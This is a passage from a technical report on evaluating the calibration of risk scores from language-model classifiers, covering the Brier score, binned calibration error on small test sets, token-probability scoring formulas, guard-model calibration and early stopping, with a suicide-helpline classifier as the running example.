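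Improper measures can also get worse when the probabilities improve. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX by adjusting its probabilities to the observed frequencies. Every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and F1 at the 10% threshold got worse because the higher probabilities put more women with benign tumours above the threshold.

The Brier score is hard to interpret because it depends on the prevalence. Predicting the prevalence for every transcript gives a Brier score of 0.090 when 10% of transcripts are positive and 0.21 when 30% are, as in the helpline's high-risk task. Van Calster and colleagues describe a scaled version, 1 minus the model's Brier score divided by that of the constant prediction. This scaled score is −0.25 for the original scores in the example and 0.18 for the calibrated ones. Some papers sum the squared errors for both the yes and no answers,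 which doubles the Brier score.

### Calibration error and refinement error

The expected loss under any proper scoring rule is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement error. Let $c$ be the observed frequency of positives among transcripts with score $s$. For the Brier score,

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of }(s-c)^2 + \text{average of }c(1-c)$$

The calibration error is the left-hand average. In the example it is 0.15 × 0.50² + 0.85 × 0.027² = 0.038, and nearly all of it comes from the 150 transcripts that scored 0.90. The refinement error is 0.15 × 0.24 + 0.85 × 0.045 = 0.074. The two add up to the Brier score of 0.112. The log loss of 0.386 is likewise the sum of a calibration error of 0.124 and a refinement error of 0.262.

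*Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) gives these terms a practical meaning. Suppose someone may replace each score with any other number but may not look at the transcripts again. The calibration error is the most that this could lower the loss, and the refinement error is the loss that would remain. A constant score of 0.10 has no calibration error and a refinement error of 0.090, which no replacement can reduce. In the example, replacing the scores would remove most of the loss that separates the model from its calibrated version, while lowering the 0.074 would take a model that gets more information out of the transcripts.

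### Why 60 calls are too few for a binned error

An ECE computed on Ma and colleagues' 60 test calls would reveal little about calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model scored five groups of 12 calls at 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80. The expected number of positives would be 18, the same as the number in the helpline's test. The group scored at 0.40 would have 4.8 expected positives, but a particular test might contain 3 or 7. The ECE counts gaps in either direction as error, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

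Over many such tests, the average ECE of this perfectly calibrated model would be 0.083. Splitting each group in half to make ten bins of six calls would raise the average to 0.118, which is higher than the 0.098 of the badly calibrated model in the example of 1,000 transcripts. With 6,000 calls in five bins, the average would be about 0.008.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, also found that the binned error was consistently large in a million simulated tests of a perfectly calibrated image classifier, each with 200 examples and 15 bins. Choosing a recalibration method by binned error gave the right choice for three of ten real image classifiers, judged by a more careful estimate of the true error. Their own version of the error, which uses bins with equal numbers of examples and adds bins only as long as the observed frequencies keep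 rising with the scores, gave the right choice for seven.

The bias is largest for the best-calibrated models, so a small test set also understates how much one model improves on another. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) shows this with simulated models at three levels of calibration.

Confidence intervals can have the same bias. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour*, a study of hospital patients with schizophrenia, reports an ECE of 0.068 for its best-calibrated model, with an interval from 0.059 to 0.142. The estimate is close to the bottom of the interval, as we would expect if the researchers used the bootstrap, because resampling adds random gaps to those already in the data.

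Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a recalibration function on part of the test data, measure how much it lowers a suitable loss on the rest, and repeat this with the parts rotated. On average the result is never above the true calibration error, so a clearly positive value is evidence of miscalibration. A value near zero from 60 calls would not be evidence of good calibration, because the function may have had too little data to find the error. Berta and colleagues also prove that no unbiased estimator of calibration error exists, even in the simplest setting.

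The Brier score is safer on a small test set because it needs no bins and is unbiased. It is still noisy. For the perfectly calibrated model above, it would be about 0.13, with a standard error of about 0.03.

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) mention a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for a calibration curve. At the helpline's prevalence of 30%, that takes about 670 test calls, more than twice the 297 in the whole high-risk dataset. For small datasets, they consider it defensible to report only the intercept and slope. Even mean calibration is uncertain with 60 calls, because if a perfectly calibrated model predicts 18 positives, the actual number could easily be anywhere from 13 to 23.

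Their later guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists a calibration plot and a measure of clinical utility among four essential items to report. For tests on data from the same population as the training data, as in the helpline study, the preprint sets a looser standard and accepts the ratio of observed to expected positives and the calibration slope.

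### One caller, two calibrated scores

A calibrated score describes a group of transcripts, so two calibrated models can give the same caller very different scores. Take the example's calibrated model as model A, and add a model B that scores 200 transcripts 0.25 and the other 800 transcripts 0.0625. The 100 positives could be distributed like this:

| | Model B: 0.25 | Model B: 0.0625 |
|---|---|---|
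| Model A: 0.40 | 100 transcripts, 45 positive | 50 transcripts, 15 positive |
| Model A: 0.047 | 100 transcripts, 5 positive | 750 transcripts, 35 positive |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. For 50 callers, A gives a 40% risk and B gives 6%, while the observed frequency among them is 30%. Model A has the better Brier score, 0.074 against 0.084, but that doesn't make 40% the right risk for these callers. The reference class problem, as statisticians call it, is that everyone belongs to many groups and the frequency depends on which group one counts.

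Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how large these disagreements can be. They trained 59,400 models to predict whether an ovarian tumour is malignant and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models differed in statistical method, predictor definitions, the hospital whose patients they were trained on and the random sample of patients. The average AUC was 0.92 to 0.93.

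When only the random sample varied, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. When everything varied, the average span was 0.39 even with 10,000 patients, and for one patient it was 0.99. At a 10% threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a patient. Some of this variation probably arose because some models were less well calibrated than others.

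A model can improve decisions on average without giving a reliable number for each patient, so Barreñada and colleagues don't dismiss such models, but they think doctors should tell patients how uncertain the number is. A helpline could check how uncertain its own scores are with little extra work. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned five models in two languages on the high-risk task. Comparing the ten scores for each test call, after recalibration, would show how much a caller's apparent risk depends on the choice of model.

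### Calibrated overall, wrong for a group

Suppose that 50 of the 150 callers with a score of 0.40 are under 18, and that 30 of these minors and 30 of the 100 adults are high risk. The score matches the overall rate of 40%, but it is 20 points too low for the minors and 10 points too high for the adults. A threshold of 0.5 would flag none of these minors, although 60% of them are high risk. A single reliability diagram for all callers can't reveal this error, but separate diagrams by age would if each group had enough calls.

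Checking calibration separately for each group can still miss miscalibration in smaller groups within it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender that assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the community's average chance of repaying a loan. The predictions are calibrated for the community as a whole but unfair to the members who would certainly repay.

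Multicalibration is a stricter standard than ordinary calibration because it requires a model to be approximately calibrated for every group in a chosen collection. Groups such as women, minors, and women who mention a bereavement may overlap. An algorithm can learn a multicalibrated model step by step from labelled examples, and applying the algorithm to an existing model provably doesn't increase the squared error.

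Multicalibration is difficult for a helpline because the number of labelled examples needed grows quickly as the groups get smaller. Splitting 18 positive calls by age and sex would leave only a few in each group. It is more practical where labels are plentiful. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies multicalibration to scores that estimate whether a language model's answer is reliable, with groups such as questions about biology or medicine.

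### Calibration on a German crisis line

Few studies of crisis conversations report calibration. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction* (Thomas, 2025) reports it for 1,348 chats from krisenchat, a German text service for young people. The users were aged 14 to 25, and the chats were split into 1,011 for training and 337 for testing. Three trained raters agreed on one of three labels for each chat, based on the Columbia scale: not suicidal, suicidal ideation, or advanced suicidal engagement, which covers methods, intent and attempts.

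The classifier used XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, to turn each message into a list of numbers, and a smaller network used the sequence to produce a probability for each label. The baseline classifier used older word vectors. The macro AUC, the average over the three labels, was 0.89 for the encoder model and 0.77 for the baseline. The table also gives reliability, the study's term for the part of each Brier score that measures calibration error.

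| Label | AUC, encoder | AUC, baseline | Calibration error, encoder | Calibration error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Suicidal ideation | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Advanced suicidal engagement | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.008 | 0.011 |

The encoder model had an average Brier score of 0.10 and a log loss of 0.50, compared with 0.18 and 0.92 for the baseline. In the article's breakdown of the Brier score, nearly all of the 0.08 gap is refinement, which means that the encoder model was better at telling the chats apart. The calibration errors of the two models differ by less than 0.002 on average, which contradicts the article's claim that these figures show better calibration. The breakdown also gives a value of 0.863 for a term that cannot exceed 0.222, which is probably 0.086 with a misplaced decimal point.

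The article reports a 44% improvement in the Brier score over the baseline model. The improvement is about 55% over a constant prediction of one third for each label.

The calibration curves showed that, for the two suicidal labels, scores above 0.5 were too low and lower scores were too high. The model was therefore underconfident on these labels, unlike the one in the invented example. The probability it gave that a chat was not suicidal was too high at every level, which is the more dangerous error for a crisis service. Thomas concludes that the model needs recalibration before anyone uses it.

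These results come from an artificial mix of chats. The study included only 500 of the 2,886 eligible chats without suicidal thoughts, then duplicated randomly chosen test chats from the rarer labels until each label made up a third of the test set, which grew from 337 to 420 chats. A model calibrated on this mix will overestimate risk in a service where most chats are not suicidal. Training also stopped when accuracy on the test set no longer improved, so the published figures are probably somewhat too good.

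Thomas also measured clinical utility by net benefit, the share of true positives minus a penalty for false positives that depends on the threshold. For advanced suicidal engagement, the encoder model had a net benefit of 0.20 to 0.25 at thresholds from 0.15 to 0.30, higher than flagging everyone or no one. The baseline did worse than flagging everyone. If these figures come from the balanced test set, flagging everyone would give a net benefit of about 0.22 at a threshold of 0.15 and about 0.05 at 0.30. The model's advantage would then be about 0.15 or more at 0.30, but at most 0.03 at 0.15, the threshold a service would prefer if it feared missing at-risk callers. Thomas warns that the calibration errors may make the reported net benefits too high.

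## Whether yes and no token probabilities are risk estimates

Many developers of transcript classifiers call the probability of "yes" a risk, but few test its calibration. In *MDD-LLM*, for example, Sha, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on UK Biobank health records to answer whether a person has major depression, and they describe the probability of the answer as a risk score. There is a reasonable argument for this interpretation, but it depends on conditions that many classifiers don't meet.

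### The argument from the training loss

Fine-tuning on the answer token minimises cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule, so expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. A large language model is flexible enough to give nearly any probability to any transcript, so with enough training data, the probability of "yes" should approach the frequency of yes labels among similar transcripts in the population the data came from.

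Suppose a share $q$ of a group of similar transcripts has a yes label, and the model gives them all the same probabilities. Its expected loss on the group is

$$-q \ln P(\text{yes}) - (1-q)\ln P(\text{no})$$

The expected loss is lowest when $P(\text{yes}) = q$ and $P(\text{no}) = 1-q$, which leaves no probability for any other token. If $q$ is 0.3, the expected loss is 0.61 when the model gives "yes" 0.3 and "no" 0.7, and 1.64 when it gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1.

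The argument holds when there is enough training data. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, used US census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from ten facts such as age and place of birth. They fitted gradient-boosted trees, which usually minimise the same kind of loss, to 1.5 million people and tested them on 160,000 others. The trees' expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.00 to two decimal places. A training set that large contains many nearly identical people with different incomes, so a model can learn a frequency from them. The helpline study had only 237 training calls, all different from one another.

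### What goes wrong with a few hundred transcripts

Training minimises the average loss on the training transcripts, which can differ greatly from the expected loss in the population. Each helpline transcript occurs once and has one label, so the frequency of "yes" among identical transcripts is always 0 or 1. The training loss is therefore lowest when the model has memorised every label and gives it a probability of 1.

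Suppose a model answers every training call correctly, with the logits of "yes" and "no" 2 apart, so that each correct label has a probability of 0.88. Doubling the gap to 4 raises this probability to 0.98 and lowers the training loss from 0.127 to 0.018. If the model answers 80% of new calls correctly, the same doubling raises the loss on those calls from 0.527 to 0.818, because the wrong answers also become more extreme. The loss on the new calls is lowest at a gap of 1.39, which gives a probability of 0.80. The AUC is the same for all three gaps, so it does not measure this overconfidence.

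Even with unlimited data, the score would reflect label errors, because it approaches the frequency of the labels. With the 3% error rate per item assumed earlier, 8.7% of calls that should be negative get a positive label. A model that had learned the label frequencies perfectly would score these calls at 0.087 or more. It would be calibrated against the operators' entries but would still overstate the risk. Even without label errors, the score would be the chance that the operator recorded a severe item, not the chance of a suicide attempt.

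Prevalence may also differ between the training population and the people a service would use the model on. Of the 274,348 people in the depression study, 12,715 (4.6%) had the diagnosis. The best model's reported sensitivity (84.1%), specificity (83.6%) and positive predictive value (79.7%) are only possible together if about 43% of the test set was positive. Sha and colleagues describe only an 80:20 split by patient, but presumably they left out most of the people without the diagnosis.

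If they did the same in training, a score of 0.80 would considerably overstate the risk, even from a model calibrated on that mix. The full cohort has about 16 times as many healthy people per depressed person as the test set, so the 4 to 1 odds of depression implied by that score become about 1 to 4, a risk of 20%. This assumes that the researchers picked the healthy participants at random. Ma and colleagues did not artificially balance their high-risk task, but its 30% prevalence applies only to calls of five to ten minutes with a usable record. The prevalence among all calls to the helpline is unknown.

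The last problem is that all five language models in the helpline study had already been instruction-tuned, meaning trained further to follow requests. Cruz and colleagues found that this training pushes scores towards 0 and 1 whatever the evidence. They gave Mixtral 8x7B between two and ten facts about each person. The standard deviation of the scores was between 0.02 and 0.06 for the base model and between 0.16 and 0.41 for the instruction-tuned version. Even when the model was given only a person's race and place of birth, which are weak predictors of income, the instruction-tuned scores were spread much more widely than the base model's. Fine-tuning on new labels can correct this in principle, but it is unclear how much 15 updates per pass can correct.

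### One call, three scores

Even developers who accept the argument have to choose a formula. The invented call used earlier to explain the softmax gave "no" a probability of 0.644, "yes" 0.237, and "The" and "I" 0.119 between them. Here are its scores under the three formulas in use:

| Formula | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| P(yes) divided by P(yes) + P(no) | 0.237 / 0.881 | 0.269 |
| P(yes) alone | 0.237 | 0.237 |
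| Probability of the generated answer, or 1 minus it if the answer is "no" | 1 − 0.644 | 0.356 |

Ma and colleagues used the formula in the top row, and Bigan and Dufour, in their study of predictions from few patients, used the one in the bottom row. The formulas differ in how they handle the 0.119. The top one ignores it, the middle one in effect counts it as "no", and the bottom one counts it as whichever answer the model didn't give.

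The bottom formula can therefore reverse the order of two calls. A call with a P(yes) of 0.40 and a P(no) of 0.41 gets the answer "no" and a score of 0.59, while a call with a P(yes) of 0.41 and a P(no) of 0.40 gets the answer "yes" and a score of only 0.41. This probably had little effect in Bigan and Dufour's study, where every reply matched one of the two permitted answers and nearly all the probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

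The other two formulas can also rank calls differently. Take a call with P(yes) = 0.05 and P(no) = 0.02, and another with P(yes) = 0.45 and P(no) = 0.50. Dividing by the sum gives 0.71 and 0.47, so the first call ranks higher, but P(yes) alone ranks the second higher. In the first call the model put 93% of its probability on tokens other than yes or no, so the score of 0.71 is based on only the remaining 7%. In the helpline study, such a call could score 0.71 and still count as a "no", because the team counted answers it couldn't parse as negative. Developers can rule this out by reporting the total probability of the permitted answers. After fine-tuning on the answer token, this total should be close to 1, and the formulas then agree.

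### Spelling, letters and hidden probabilities

Each permitted answer can have several spellings. Suppose a model gives "yes" 0.30, "Yes" 0.25, "no" 0.35 and "No" 0.02. The score, which is the probability of yes divided by the total for yes and no, is 0.46 from the lower-case tokens alone and 0.60 when both spellings of each answer are included. The developer should add the probabilities of the spellings, not their logits. If an answer is longer than one token, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it.

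Some developers use letters instead of words, so that both answers are single tokens. But models may be biased towards one letter or one position in the list. Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the two scores. Suppose the evidence in a call puts the logit of the risky answer 1 below that of the safe answer, for a score of 0.269, and the model adds 1 to the logit of "A" whichever answer it stands for. The score is 0.50 when "A" is the risky answer and 0.12 when "B" is. Averaging the two scores gives 0.31. Averaging the logit differences before converting them to a probability gives 0.269, so that is the better way to cancel a constant bias.

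If "A" always has the same meaning, a constant bias toward one letter shifts every score in the same direction and does not change the AUC. Assigning the letters at random for each transcript removes the shift on average, but with only one draw per transcript it adds noise to the ranking. The invented call, for example, would score either 0.50 or 0.12 depending on the draw.

Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities these formulas need. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) left Claude and Gemini out of its 2024 comparison for this reason. Other APIs return only the few most probable tokens. If "yes" is missing from a list of five and the fifth token has a probability of 0.002, then P(yes) is at most 0.002. If developers record it as zero, all such transcripts get the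 same score. Each positive-negative pair among them then counts as half a pair in the AUC, and a single positive among them makes the log loss infinite.

If an interface hides token probabilities but lets users add a constant to a token's logit, an evaluator can still recover the scores. To find out whether a score is at least 0.2, the evaluator adds 1.39 to the "yes" logit and checks whether the model now answers "yes". Ten such checks, each halving the remaining range, locate a score to within 0.001. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* proves that a single check per transcript, with a random threshold, is enough for an unbiased estimate of the Brier score. But with 60 test calls, the random thresholds alone could add a standard error of up to 0.075, compared with about 0.03 from the choice of calls in a typical test of that size.

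### Models that reason before they answer

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning usually contains the conclusion, so the probability of "yes" at the answer token is close to 0 or 1. This probability measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning and leaves out the uncertainty about which reasoning the model would write.

To recover that uncertainty, the developer can run the model several times and average P(yes) over the runs. If seven runs out of ten end at 0.99 and three at 0.01, the average is 0.70, whereas a single run would have given either 0.99 or 0.01. Ten runs take ten times as much compute as one, and they still estimate a probability of 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.14. The average still describes only the model's behaviour, so it needs a calibration test like any other score.

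Yoon, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CLSGen*, object to token probabilities because these probabilities depend on how the model splits text into tokens and don't reflect its full reasoning. They instead use a classification layer that takes the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the model writes an explanation. They train this layer together with the explanations. When they trained it without the explanations, the model lost the ability to write, and its output was mostly gibberish after the eleventh pass.

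The new classification layer doesn't settle whether the score is a risk estimate. Yoon and colleagues' main aim is precise probability estimation, but their main measure is AUC, which doesn't test how accurate the probabilities are. The layer is also trained to minimise cross-entropy on the same labels, so it has the same problems with small samples, noisy labels and prevalence.

### Untuned models on uncertain outcomes

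The best early evidence on token probabilities as risks is the census study by Cruz and colleagues. The outcome there is uncertain by design, since people with the same ten facts have different incomes. A good model should often give scores in the middle of the range. The team tested 17 models from 2024 or earlier without fine-tuning, and these are some of the results on the income task:

| Model | AUC | ECE | Accuracy |
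|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.83 | 0.17 | 65% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.16 | 78% |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 37% |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.90 | 0.00 | 82% |

Most of the language models ranked people better than a logistic regression trained on 1.5 million examples, but all had far worse calibration. The extreme case was the instruction-tuned Gemma, which confidently predicted a high income for practically everyone, although only 37% of people had one. Its AUC was still 0.84.

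The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B had the same AUC but were miscalibrated in opposite directions. The base model's scores clustered around 0.5, and its confidence was on average 7 points below its accuracy, while the instruction-tuned version's confidence was 22 points above. Instruction tuning usually made calibration worse, though not for Mixtral 8x7B.

A later study, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025), found a different kind of error. It tested four models, without training them on the task, on up to 1,000 rows from each of 31 datasets in fields such as finance, medicine and transport. GPT-4o-mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights had a median AUC of 0.71 and a median ECE of 0.17.

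On many datasets the calibration curve lay entirely above or below the diagonal, so the scores were consistently too low or too high. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models often identify which features matter but misjudge how common the outcome is. This error can occur together with the overconfidence found earlier, although they present the two findings as contradictory. A wrong base rate shifts the calibration intercept, so a developer who measures only the slope would miss this error.

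On many tasks, the models were still right more often when these scores were closer to 0 or 1, especially where the AUC was high. But good performance on one question was weak evidence of good performance on another. When GPT-4o-mini predicted other columns of the same datasets, only 19% of the variation in AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between questions about the same data.

Showing a model a few labelled examples does not fix the problem. When Bigan and Dufour did this, the Brier scores were very poor until they recalibrated the probabilities.

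These models often ranked cases well but gave inaccurate probabilities. None was fine-tuned for its task, and all of them read tables turned into text, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning on labelled conversations would correct the probabilities.

### Risk of the outcome and confidence in the answer

The best evidence on fine-tuned models comes from safety classifiers, also called guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to read a chat with an AI system and answer whether a message is safe. Many studies of these classifiers measure confidence in the answer instead of risk. For example, if a classifier scores a chat 0.10 for "unsafe", its answer is "safe" and its confidence in that answer is 0.90.

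A classifier's confidence in its predicted labels can be perfectly calibrated while its risk scores are not. Suppose it scores 100 chats at 0.10, of which 20 are unsafe, and another 100 at 0.90, all of them unsafe. Its confidence is 0.90 on all 200 chats, and it labels 80 of the first group and all of the second correctly. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, and the calibration error of its confidence is zero. But both risk scores are 10 percentage points too low, and the low-scoring chats, which matter a great deal to a crisis service, are unsafe at twice the predicted rate.

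In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the confidence of nine safety classifiers on 12 public benchmarks as P(unsafe) / (P(unsafe) + P(safe)), or the same ratio for equivalent words. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for users' messages (WildGuard) and 11.4% for AI replies (MD-Judge). On one benchmark, most predictions by WildGuard and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard had a confidence between 90% and 100%. Liu and colleagues conclude that such classifiers tend to be overconfident.

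Overconfidence can't explain all of their results. On messages written to trick an AI system into misbehaving (jailbreaks), WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. At that F1, at most 13.4% of its answers were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong answers. At least 21 points of the ECE must therefore come from answers whose accuracy was higher than their confidence. Either WildGuard was mostly underconfident on these messages or one of the two figures is wrong.

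### Good ranking and poor calibration after fine-tuning

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a safety classifier, LLaDA-Guard, and compares it with 12 existing ones. The average precision figures are means over six benchmarks that mix safe and unsafe messages. The other columns also include a seventh benchmark of only harmless prompts.

| Classifier | Average precision | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
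|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.326 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.474 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.84 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.687 |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard ranked messages best of the 13 models, but its ECE was worse than that of Llama Guard 3, which ranked them much less well. Llama Guard 4 has a log loss of 1.687, whereas giving every message a score of 0.5 would produce a log loss of 0.693. Its Brier score is far better than the 0.25 that this constant score would get, so its high log loss must come from a small number of wrong scores very close to 0 or 1.

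The developers of these classifiers fine-tuned them on far more examples than a helpline has, 40,000 for LLaDA-Guard. So the argument from the training loss fails, at least in part, even when data are plentiful. One reason is that the test and training populations differ. Qwen3Guard's ECE ranged from 0.03 on one benchmark to 0.27 on another, and a single score can't be calibrated for several populations with different prevalence. Benchmarks also define "unsafe" differently. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in its strict mode, which probably gives higher scores than a benchmark with a lenient definition would justify.

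Lek and colleagues blame training on a single answer token, which lets a model rely on a few telling words. When they revealed prompts to the classifiers a tenth at a time, the probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly 1 when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. In another test, they attached the same 250 safe replies to a safe prompt and then to an unsafe one, and asked the classifiers to judge the reply. Qwen3Guard's average probability of "unsafe" was 0.39 higher with the unsafe prompt, so it partly measured the user's message and was not simply the probability that the reply was unsafe.

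LLaDA-Guard instead estimates how probable the text would be if the message were unsafe and if it were safe, then converts the difference between the two log-probabilities into a score. The conversion assumes that half of all messages are unsafe, so in a service where 1% are, the score is no more reliable as a risk estimate than the others. The results don't prove that the method causes the better calibration, because LLaDA-Guard also differs from its rivals in its base model and training data. The researchers did run the same trained model as an ordinary answer-token classifier, but they report only its average precision and F1, both lower.

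### Training on a probability instead of a label

If training on a yes/no label for each transcript pushes a model's estimates towards 0 and 1, a developer could train it on probabilities instead. In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier this way to estimate, from the first few tokens of an AI system's reply, how likely the full reply is to be unsafe. They had the AI system finish each reply 16 times and used the share of unsafe endings as the training target. If 4 of the 16 are unsafe, the target is 0.25, and the cross-entropy for that example is lowest when the model predicts 0.25, so the model can learn a frequency without many similar examples.

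On prompts from the PKU safety dataset, with Qwen3-8B writing the replies, ProbGuard had an ECE of 0.025 after ten tokens. The best of 13 rival methods had 0.098, and Qwen3Guard had 0.266. ProbGuard's Brier score was 0.014, of which about 0.005 is probably noise from using only 16 endings. ProbGuard had the lowest Brier score in all nine combinations of dataset and AI system, and the lowest ECE in eight.

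The comparison favours ProbGuard because most of its rivals learned to judge the given text, while the test required predicting how often the continuation would be unsafe. Huang and colleagues also used their own judging model to produce the target shares. That model agreed with the PKU dataset's labels on 94% of replies, and ProbGuard may have learned its mistakes. Still, this is the most direct demonstration that answer-type training can give usable probabilities when the target is itself a probability.

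A helpline can't replay a call 16 times, but it could have several counsellors rate the same transcript. If three of four mark a plan as present, the training target would be 0.75 instead of 1. A score trained this way would estimate the share of counsellors who would rate the caller high risk, not the chance of an attempt.

### Percentages that a model states in words

Developers can also ask a model to write a percentage. This number is generated text, and "90%" may be the model's most probable answer without any token having a probability of 0.90. Studies comparing stated percentages with token probabilities disagree, mainly because they test different things.

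Bentegeac and colleagues gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam and asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. Nearly all the stated confidences were above 80, in multiples of five, whether the answer was right or wrong. For GPT-4o, the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.70 using the stated confidence and 0.87 using the probability of the answer token. For Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model, the AUCs were 0.51 and 0.71. The token probability separated right from wrong answers better for all nine models, although most were still overconfident.

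That test measures confidence in answers that can be checked as right or wrong. Cruz and colleagues instead asked models for the probability of an uncertain outcome. On the income task, the stated probabilities were better calibrated than the token probabilities for nearly all of the instruction-tuned models. For GPT-4o mini, stating the probability reduced the ECE from 0.24 to 0.05, though it also reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.83. Stated probabilities were often worse calibrated for base models, such as Mistral 7B, whose ECE rose from 0.20 to 0.36. Huang and colleagues found that stated percentages had a lower Brier score than a token-based method in all nine combinations they tested.

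The results are consistent if token probabilities are better for ranking and stated numbers are sometimes better for calibration. Stated numbers are often round, so many transcripts tie, which may be why stated numbers rank them less well. An instruction-tuned model may also have learned from its training text how often people with certain jobs earn a certain amount, and can state that rate even when it gives one answer token nearly all the probability.

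Asking the model to state a percentage is unlikely to help with a classifier like the helpline's. Ma and colleagues trained their models to reply with one word, so fine-tuning did not teach them to write percentages. A tuned model would have to rely on abilities it had before fine-tuning, which the training may have damaged.

### What a developer may claim

Without a calibration test, the probability of "yes" supports only claims about ranking, which is all Ma and colleagues use it for. A supervisor's screen could show each call's position among recent calls, such as "higher than 95% of last month's calls". That statement is correct even if the scores are poorly calibrated, and supervisors are less likely to mistake it for a probability than they would a bare 0.95.

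A developer can call the score a risk once it passes a calibration test on held-out transcripts from the service that will use it, at the prevalence found there and with the same prompt and formula that the service will use. The claim should name the outcome, because the probability that an operator will mark an item differs from the probability of harm. If the scores fail the test, the developer can recalibrate them and retest them on other transcripts.

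The helpline's 60 test calls are too few for such a test, but they do support a rougher estimate of risk. Of the 22 calls that the English Llama flagged, 16 had a high-risk label (73%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 87%). Of the 38 calls it didn't flag, 2 had a high-risk label (5%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 17%). These are observed frequencies, so they depend on how common high-risk calls are in the test set, but not on whether the token probabilities are right.

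## Early stopping and the choice of a checkpoint

The longer a developer trains a model on a small set of transcripts, the closer its scores usually move to 0 and 1. The stopping point therefore affects both how well the scores rank new transcripts and how far they are from true probabilities. Most training software can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data. Early stopping means ending training when performance on the validation set stops improving and keeping the best checkpoint.

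### Overfitting on a few hundred transcripts

Manoharan, Nallusamy and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to check whether an automated debt-collection agent had followed its company's rules. The model reads a transcript and fills in a form with 18 fields. They trained low-rank adapters on 188 transcripts and kept 21 for validation. The adapters had 167.8 million trainable weights, almost 900,000 per training transcript.

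The training loss fell from 0.322 to 0.017. The validation loss reached its lowest value, 0.1305, at step 60 (a step is one update of the weights) and then rose. By step 100 it was about nine times the training loss, or roughly 0.15. After step 60, the model kept getting better at reproducing the training forms but got worse at filling in new ones.

A yes/no classifier overfits in the same way, and the loss function helps explain why. The size of a transcript's gradient on the model's logits is the difference between its score and its label (1 or 0). Late in training, a positive transcript with a score of 0.98 has a gradient of only 0.02. A similar transcript with the same score that an operator wrongly labelled negative has a gradient of 0.98, as much as 49 correctly labelled ones. The later updates therefore mostly fit transcripts that don't follow the general pattern, such as unusual calls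 and labelling mistakes. The model can fit those only by learning details of the particular calls, which don't help it score new ones.

The figure of 60 steps is uncertain even for this dataset, so it is a poor guide for other developers. According to the article, the team trained for eight passes with 32 transcripts per step, but that would take only 48 steps. With 16 per step, step 60 would be the end of the fifth pass. The article also gives a total of 219 transcripts, although the two sets add up to 209. The team made twenty of the examples by copying transcripts and changing only the agent's opening disclosure. If the random split put an original in the training set and its copy in the validation set, the validation loss would be too low and might start to rise too late.

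The validation loss also covered every word of the form, so it doesn't show when any single field was at its best. On 53 new transcripts, the model answered "pass" every time in the call-outcome field and missed all five failures. A developer who needs one particular yes/no answer should track the loss on that answer separately.

### Each measure picks a different checkpoint

Suppose a validation set has six transcripts, three of them positive, and a developer compares an early checkpoint with a late one.

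| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
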